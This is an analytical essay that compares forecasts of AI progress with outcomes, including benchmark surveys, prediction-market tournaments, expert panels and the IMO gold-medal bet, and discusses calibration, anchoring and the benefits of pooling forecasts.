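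The lists also left out the largest surprises. As Benaich notes in *Full Reference for LLMs*, the 2019 edition came out on 28 June, so its six forecasts covered the period in which OpenAI published GPT-3. One forecast was that start-ups applying recent language research would raise over $100 million, but none was about a new language model. The 2022 edition appeared seven weeks before ChatGPT. It correctly predicted that a technology giant would invest more than $1 billion in a company such as OpenAI, but it did not predict ChatGPT. The longest record therefore suggests that people rarely foresee the largest breakthroughs, though they can often tell which half-finished projects will succeed.

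### A survey that asked for numbers

Numerical forecasts avoid some of these problems, because anyone can see how far off they were. AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, ran a survey of such forecasts with the AI Futures Project, the research group that Kokotajlo leads. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. The final ranking covers 413 forecasters, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The aggregate forecast is the median of their estimates.

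Five questions were about benchmark scores at the end of 2025, one about revenue and one about public concern. (Annualised revenue is a single month's revenue times twelve.)

| Measure | Value respondents saw | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = a strong engineer's solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
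| Cybench, tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

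Epoch AI analysed the results and judged that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had a mixed record on everything else. This is good evidence that extrapolation works for benchmarks, since scores rose a lot in a year and the median forecast still came close on most of them.

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, however. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3's reported score of 24% was already above what the median early respondent had expected for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement overcorrected, and their high forecasts almost cancelled out the earlier low ones. In Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, a smaller group of 15 forecasters predicted 65.7%, about 25 points too high.

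The biggest benchmark error was on Cybench. Epoch AI found that some respondents had thought the test looked hard and had not extrapolated from earlier scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores that might draw scrutiny. The starting value was also too low because the organisers did not know that US government evaluators had already measured o1 at 45%.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the answer, and the average was 81%. That is almost perfect calibration, but because everyone predicted the same five outcomes, it is much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate questions would be. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

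The revenue forecast was the least accurate. The organisers' starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total by December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold from the correct starting point. The outdated figure explains roughly half of the error, and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest.

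In four more questions, respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave this a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, 30% for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 40% for persuasion. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion. Epoch AI counts the other three as having happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But OpenAI had also changed how it rated the weapons risk, and in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues had expected that question to go unresolved. Leaving out the weapons question would improve the score to 0.14.

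The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Despite these high expectations, the group underestimated revenue by almost half. Those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected them later, so accuracy over one year is little help in deciding whose forecast to believe for the next decade.

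### Whether the usual error has reversed

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey and reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she answered a week before o3 was announced. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low. She remarks that this is the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice.

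The whole group's forecasts support only half of that reversal. The group underestimated revenue, but of its five benchmark forecasts, one was too high, two were clearly too low and two were almost exactly right. It also overestimated public concern. Epoch AI thinks people who work on technology may have exaggerated how much others think about it.

This is consistent with the long list of advances that failed to arrive on time. Executives and commentators tend to choose striking things to predict. In the survey, the organisers chose the questions, and respondents who expected little progress could enter a low number. This format removes much of the selection effect that Taylor warned about, and most of the apparent tendency to expect too much.

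### Forecasts for 2026

The survey for 2026 closed on 25 January, and its questions run to the end of the year. Its topics include revenue, public opinion, how much AI speeds up programming and how fast METR's time horizon doubles. Cotra published her own forecasts for several of these measures on 14 January and soon found one of her forecasts much too low.

She had predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. The record was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she had added a few in case progress was speeding up. She changed her mind after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, as she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). That estimate had a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours,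 but she now guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. If she had lowered her 2026 benchmark forecasts in response to her 2025 results, they would have been less accurate.

Other forecasters also came to expect faster progress. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that AI programming agents had improved faster than the project's staff expected. On Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, users copied the survey's question about the time horizon. In March, the odds on *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of just under four months, compared with the seven months that METR had measured from 2019 to 2024.

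Cotra had also expected a score of about 80% on the three original tiers of FrontierMath by the end of the year. By June, users betting in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave 99% odds that AI would reach that score, and nearly the same odds for a harder fourth tier.

In January she had also named five tasks she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about 20%. She reviewed them on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly done two of the easier five: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably make a simple visual novel, a game in which players choose their way through a story. A coherent four-minute film looked close, and she was unsure whether an AI could organise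 a child's birthday party from start to finish.

She thought AI had met one of the five harder milestones in spirit, because it could do mathematical research good enough for a leading journal, though perhaps not write the paper. It was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. She estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster overall than she had predicted, although in January several people she respected had told her that her forecasts were probably too bullish.

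Her probabilities may still prove accurate. They imply about five successes out of ten by the end of December, and by a generous count there were four by August. She also points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

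## Whether a crowd can set fair odds: tournaments and expert surveys

Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high, and some of her 2026 forecasts were too low. Averaging many people's forecasts should cancel out some errors of this kind. A crowd might therefore give fair (well-calibrated) odds on a breakthrough even if none of its members could say what the breakthrough would be.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports a survey of AI researchers, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) accepted that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable and that experts in politics had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But they argued that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had been impressively regular, so AI experts might be able to use similar trends. They added that a combined forecast is often much better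 than a random individual's.

For probabilities, the gain from averaging follows an exact rule. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance, which measures how much they disagree. Here are two invented groups of three people forecasting an event that then happens:

| Forecasts | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average forecast |
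|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 80% | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 10%, 20%, 30% | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

Averaging forecasts helps when a group's members disagree widely, but does almost nothing when they all think the event unlikely. A crowd's odds on AI are therefore less useful the more its members share the same errors.

### The Metaculus tournament of 2020–21

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, which ran them as a tournament with prize money. The questions covered benchmark scores, numbers of new papers, computing power and economic indicators such as share prices. Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

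Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each quantity, and Prieto checked where the true value fell in it. If a crowd has no bias, about a quarter of the true values should fall in each quarter of its distributions. Over all 69 questions Prieto found no bias, but only because errors on different subjects cancelled out. Sorting the outcomes by subject gives this:

| Subject | Questions | Outcomes in the top quarter (fast progress) | Outcomes in the bottom quarter (slow progress) |
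|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 15 | 7 |
| Numbers of papers | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Computing power | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 0 | 3 |

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated nearly everything else, though their error on economic questions was small enough to be due to chance. They expected researchers to post about 9,600 papers on language processing in the year to January 2022, but researchers posted about 8,100. They also expected graphics processors to offer nearly three times the performance per dollar that was actually available in January 2022. Prieto blames a price spike caused by supply problems after the pandemic and by demand from cryptocurrency miners.

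Prieto is wary of concluding that AI does better on tests than people expect but has less effect on the world than they expect. The supercomputer rankings behind several questions mostly list machines that run scientific simulations, and short-term paper counts depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

Overall accuracy was modest. Prieto used a log score, which compares the probability a forecast assigned to the true value with the probability under an even spread over the permitted range. A score of zero means the two are equal, and each additional point means the forecast assigned twice as much probability to the true value. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, or about 1.6 times the probability under an even spread, compared with 2.17, or about 4.5 times, for all questions of this type on Metaculus. The comparison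 is a little unfair because many of the tournament's questions closed a year or more before the answer was known.

Each question attracted about 25 to 100 forecasters, and having more of them did not improve accuracy. Averaging a few dozen forecasts probably removes most of the individual error, but adding 50 more people who read the same evidence the same way won't remove the error they share.

### Anchoring on the current record

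The tournament's forecasts for COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, are a clear example of a shared error. A program has to draw a box around each object and name it, and is scored from 0 to 100 on a measure called average precision. Forecasters predicted what the best score would be on three dates.

| Date | Median forecast | Middle half of the forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
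| June 2021 | 57.4 | 57.3 to 57.6 | 58.7 |
| January 2022 | 58.9 | 57.6 to 62.1 | 63.3 |
| February 2023 | 63.5 | 60.9 to 66.2 | 65.4 |

The January 2022 question closed a year before it resolved. Forecasters gave about a 7% chance to a score of at least 63.3, but Prieto saw no obvious jump in the scores during that year. Progress had continued much as before, while the crowd had expected it to slow down.

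When the question closed in February, the forecasters expected the record to barely change by June 2021. A paper published about a month later beat it. The forecasters made the same mistake on PASCAL-Context, a test of labelling every part of an image. They put half of their probability for June 2021 within a tenth of a point, but the best score was 1.5 points higher.

This is anchoring, the habit of staying too close to a number one already has. Benchmark records make this more likely because they don't change between papers. Suppose a new paper beats the record every four months on average, at random times. The record then has a 78% chance of lasting another month, but only a 5% chance of lasting a year. Someone who checks every week will usually find nothing new and may lower the forecast each time. The crowd seems to have done this with an index of image-recognition scores. Its forecast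 started close to the right answer and drifted downwards as months passed without news.

A forecaster can avoid the error by extending the trend of the past several years to estimate how many papers are likely to appear before the deadline. But trends can also mislead. The crowd overestimated the number of papers because it expected exponential growth to continue.

### Whether Metaculus beats chance

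In 2023 critics described Metaculus's record on yes-or-no questions about AI as "near chance", based on a Brier score of 0.237 for a sample of them. Metaculus replied with an analysis of all 152 resolved AI questions, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 about a quantity or date. It scored both the community prediction and the "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to users with good records and makes the combined forecast more extreme.

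| Measure (lower is better) | Community prediction | Metaculus prediction | Forecast with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| CRPS, 88 other questions | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

Metaculus argued that nobody would score 0.207 on that many questions by luck, and that random guesses would average 0.33. It also ran a simulation in which the community's probabilities were exactly right. Even then, the community scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions were hard to predict.

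"Near chance" is too harsh, but the yes-or-no record is still not very impressive. Saying 50% every time is a weak baseline, because forecasters usually know that most of the dramatic events people ask about don't happen. If 30% of the events had happened, someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

The result for quantities is stronger, with an error 44% below the baseline. But this baseline is also weak, because it spreads probability evenly over every value a question allows. A forecaster who put most of the probability near the current value might have beaten it easily too.

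Moving the community's forecasts away from the middle improved the score on yes-or-no questions but slightly worsened the score on questions about quantities. A Metaculus researcher explained that the community had already been overconfident on the quantities it got most wrong, so bolder forecasts scored even worse on them.

Crowds seem to forecast most other subjects well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, in which events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. More detailed checks found that forecasts were consistently too high or too low in some of the most consequential areas. A crowd can therefore be well calibrated overall but biased about AI benchmarks, because errors can cancel out, as they did in the 2020–21 tournament.

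### Steinhardt's contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, and MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong high-school students. Steinhardt (2022) reported the results for the first deadline in *AI forecasting one year in*.

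| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

Both scores were far above what the crowd had thought plausible. It had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025, and even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt, who would have predicted slower progress. The crowd's forecasts were closer on the other two benchmarks. Programs improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at classifying images altered to fool them.

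The forecast for MATH missed by so much because Google announced its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had announced it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high, and the surprise would have counted against the forecast for 2023 instead.

Hypermind's software also limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider spread would have brought the MMLU score within his 90% range. He was about 90% sure that the MATH score would still have exceeded his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH in 2026, which they made using software with no such limit. They gave about a one in four chance that the score would pass 50% by then, and it did so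 four years early.

The people who made MATH found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better methods. They were right. Accuracy jumped within 18 months of the benchmark's release, after Google trained Minerva further on a large amount of mathematical text. A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested a base rate that might have helped: scores on new benchmarks can rise very fast because few people have tried them. On LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

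In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with other people's. MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and MMLU reached 86.4%, at the 66th. Metaculus users did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again put almost no probability on the MMLU score. Steinhardt had warned publicly that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, because he estimated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

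Steinhardt listed possible improvements, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated how many points each would add. Most of these improvements happened, but he forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data, which also raises scores.

A participant in the Hypermind contest said they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. As with AlphaGo, part of forecasting was guessing what a laboratory had already achieved.

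### Superforecasters against experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) compared superforecasters with experts on each subject. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, according to its announcement of the results.

The 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in four stages. They could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By September 2025, when the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had given low odds to the scores that AI reached:

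| Benchmark | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The outcome of a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad surprised both groups even more. If the three benchmarks were independent, the results would be about 17 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But improvements in the same few language models raised all three scores, so the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that ratio implies.

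Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected companies to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

Pooling the XPT participants' forecasts by taking the median made them much more accurate, by about one standard deviation of individual performance. The Forecasting Research Institute also scored two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. The medians showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities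 that change slowly. Still, Grace and her colleagues had hoped that experts would use trends and that pooling would improve the result, but the XPT crowd did no better than a trend line.

Discussion between the groups may have made one forecast worse. In August 2023, Cotra and Kelsey Piper noted on Planned Obsolescence that both groups had expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only $100–180 million. OpenAI had already spent over $100 million training GPT-4 before the tournament closed. A commenter with access to the full results reported that the experts had started much higher and lowered their figures after the discussion, while the superforecasters had raised theirs by a smaller amount.

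When forecasters persuade each other, their forecasts move closer together, which reduces the benefit of averaging. Persuasion is therefore worthwhile only if the arguments reduce individual errors by more than enough to make up for that loss. Some arguments were good enough, such as one participant's use of Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress on MATH.

### Surveys of AI researchers

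Tournaments attract people who like forecasting. To find out what AI researchers in general expected, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, or 21%, replied. The respondents estimated dates for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and for 32 narrower milestones.

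The combined forecast put 20 of the milestones within ten years. It predicted that AI would write a high-school history essay good enough for a high grade by 2026, and that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022. Cotra and Piper judged in 2023 that the researchers had been reasonably well calibrated, but that language and programming had advanced faster than they expected, and robotics and game-playing more slowly.

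Grace's team surveyed researchers again in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Planned Obsolescence reports that these forecasts were less accurate than the earlier ones, even though the earlier survey took place four years before GPT-3 and this one two years after it. Researchers still expected AI to take years to write the history essay or to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert could. Cotra and Piper judge that ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached both milestones within months.

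According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 24. Researchers may have learned from recent progress, but 24 years also fits forecasters' long-standing tendency to put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away.

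These dates also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2016 Grace's team asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two answers should nearly match, but the aggregate forecast was 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. A researcher's citation count made no clear difference.

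Pooling can average out the regional disagreement, though nobody knows whether the average is close to the truth. It cannot remove an error caused by the question's wording, because everyone in the group reads the same question. Odds that change this much with the wording are not much use to someone estimating how likely a breakthrough is next year.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel of several hundred experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public, to answer new questions about AI every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and half from each person's own uncertainty. Pooling the forecasts ought to help when experts disagree that much.

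Benjamin Todd, a panel member, compared some of the panel's forecasts with events in October 2026, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% from Todd, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, end of 2026 | 23% from Todd, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
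| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion from superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that a forecaster would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

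However, the comparison is more likely to find underestimates than overestimates. By October 2026, some forecasts for the end of the year had already proved too low, but none could yet be confirmed as too high. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Still, this bias can't explain errors as large as those on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

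Other forecasters avoided this mistake about 2025. Epoch AI found that the median benchmark forecasts in the AI Digest survey were mostly close, with one clear underestimate. Most respondents came through an AI newsletter, so they may have followed AI more closely than the average member of a panel of experts from many fields.

Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, but when scores are low and growing by a constant factor, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

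The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon seem to contain a similar error. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when it asked the question in April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR had measured for 2019 to 2024, but recent models had been improving nearly twice as fast. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

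The median expert also expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts here, the reverse of the XPT. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes less than one and a half doublings, which would be about ten months at the old rate and between five and six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

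Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, both groups of panelists raised their expectations of how much AI will matter by 2040. Superforecasters had started lower and raised theirs by about twice as much. These revisions may correct some of the underestimation, but forecasters on Hypermind missed again after having a year to learn from their miss on MMLU.

Some of the panel's results are easy to mistake for odds. Its first report gave a widely discussed figure of 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched reality. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of panelists to call it rapid, could have given the same answer as someone who thought there was a 23% chance that every panelist would call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to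 a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

### Fair odds on a jump

Breakthroughs are by definition far above what most people expect, so the test of a crowd is whether its odds are fair at the high end of its forecast, rather than where its median falls. In the 2020–21 tournament, the outcome fell in the top tenth of the forecast on 8 of the 32 benchmark questions, compared with the three or so expected if the odds were fair. Most of those eight were steady gains on image tests rather than breakthroughs. But Minerva's score on MATH was a real jump, and the Hypermind crowd had given it almost no chance.

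This suggests raising a crowd's odds on unusually high benchmark scores, perhaps from 10% to about 20%. The adjustment is rough because the tournament's questions covered the same few benchmarks on several dates, so one run of good papers could affect many of the answers. It also may not apply to other kinds of surprise. Crowds expected too much from carbon capture, and most of them were right to expect little change in employment.

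Even perfect forecasts of benchmark scores would not have provided odds on the advances of 2021 and 2022 that mattered most. The tournament's questions covered image labelling, perplexity and an Atari game, but not whether a program would help programmers write code, draw from a description or hold a conversation that millions of people wanted to have. In the XPT, people who forecast well over the short term did not share a consistent view of the long-term risks, so their accuracy was little help in choosing between long-term forecasts.

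Organisers could ask about breakthroughs directly and have panels of specialists judge whether a result was large enough. But it would take a long time to find out whether the crowd's odds were fair. Suppose a crowd gives each of 40 possible breakthroughs a 5% chance, and four happen instead of the expected two. This would be only weak evidence that the odds were too low, because if the events are independent, at least four would happen about 14% of the time even if the odds were correct.

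## Forecasts of AI in mathematics, from 2021 to 2026

Mathematics is a good field for checking forecasts of breakthroughs, because people assign probabilities to famous achievements years ahead and seldom disagree for long about whether a proof is correct. The best-documented forecast concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which some of the world's best high-school students try to solve six problems over two days.

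### The olympiad bet

In their debate of November 2021, Christiano said an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky replied he would not be at all surprised by shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Christiano gave gold in 2024 a 1% or 2% chance, and gold by the end of 2025 less than 4%. Metaculus users gave about 8% for 2025, with a median date of 2039, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

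Christiano then looked through ten past olympiads and became less sure of his forecast. A gold medal usually takes five solved problems, but four had been enough more often than he remembered, and simple programs could solve some types of problem. He thought a very impressive theorem-prover would probably have failed in four of the ten years, faced a hard but possible task in four, and had a realistic chance in two. He doubled his estimate to 8%.

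In early 2022, Christiano set out the final terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They staked only their reputations as forecasters. An AI built before the contest had to be good enough to win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal for testing AI at the olympiad. Yudkowsky and Christiano dropped the Grand Challenge's requirement that developers publish their AI before the first day. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

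Several readers of the post were more optimistic than either of them. One gave 30%, and a trader who bet a new Manifold market down from 58% to 40% thought the price was a bargain. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament later that year were more sceptical. The AI experts gave gold by 2025 an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%. In May 2023, azsantosk (2023) took the optimistic side for real money in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*.

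### One point short, then gold

In July 2024 DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold, though they needed up to three days for some answers. They solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but it did not count as the hardest problem for Christiano's 4% forecast. He had written that problem 3 would count as the hardest whenever it was about combinatorics and problem 6 was about algebra, as in 2024, and DeepMind's systems did not solve problem 3.

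A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the results shocked mathematicians, few of whom had expected the programs to become so good so quickly. The models met some of the conditions people had set but not others.

| Terms | Met in July 2025? |
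|---|---|
| Gold by an AI built before the contest, within the time limits (the bet) | Yes |
| The technical capability exists by the end of 2025 (Yudkowsky's earlier wording) | Yes |
| AI solves the hardest problem (Christiano's 4%) | No, both models missed problem 6 |
| Gold by an AI that its developers had already published (the Grand Challenge) | No |

The first two rows could easily have had different answers. Christiano clarified on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that people had confused "end of 2025" with "before the 2025 IMO". If a company had announced its result months after the contest, nobody could have been sure it hadn't adjusted the system to suit the problems. OpenAI announced its result within days. The market jumped to 93% and later resolved yes, with Christiano's agreement.

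Here are the forecasts of gold by 2025, scored on the terms of the bet:

| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, soon after the market opened | 40% | 0.36 |
| A reader of Christiano's post | 30% | 0.49 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 |

Yudkowsky won the bet but scored poorly because he also thought gold was unlikely. Everyone in the table would have scored better with a forecast of 50%. Christiano's other forecast, 4% for the hardest problem, scored 0.002. In 2021, Metaculus users gave 8% to the Grand Challenge, which included a rule about publishing. Under those terms, their forecast scores 0.006 instead of 0.85.

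One event is weak evidence about who is the better forecaster. Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained a factor of only 1.1 (92% against 84%). Christiano had calculated beforehand that Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit if an AI won gold, and that he himself would gain an eighth of a bit if none did. A reader objected that this was still far too much, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update very much. Even at a factor of two per event, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take four or five independent wins like this one.

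The bet also tested only part of their disagreement. Christiano pointed out that theorem-proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment, so a surprise there would be weak evidence against his view of crowded fields. But he said a gold medal would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

In July 2026 Agence France-Presse reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores at that year's olympiad. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. Two years earlier, AI had scored just below gold.

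### Odds on the Millennium problems

Olympiad problems have known answers, so a gold medal did not show that AI could do research. Forecasts about research mostly concerned the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each since 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025. The most famous of the other six was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

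Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved one of these problems. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recounts two comments from 2024 about AI proving the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that if this ever happened, mathematicians' jobs would be the least of their problems. Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that the company was aiming for such a proof by AI.

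Forecasters were right that nothing would happen immediately. In January 2025, 75 people had answered Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, and they gave a 0.8% chance that it would happen before July. Forecasts for the rest of the decade varied a lot:

- 39% that AI would do it alone before 2030, from 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024);
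- 31% for much the same event in mid-2025, on Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*;
- 20% that AI would solve one or substantially help by 2030, from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, according to Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*.

The panel gave the lowest figure, although its question also counted AI that merely helped people and so should have drawn the highest. A 20% chance over five years is about 4% a year, which is also the historical rate of one solution in 25 years. The median expert seems to have allowed for hardly any acceleration before 2030.

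Murphy and colleagues report that the panel's median for 2040 was 60%. But the most optimistic quarter of the experts gave 81% and the most pessimistic quarter 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster says that this question did not feel harder than the others, but that only the result would show how hard it was.

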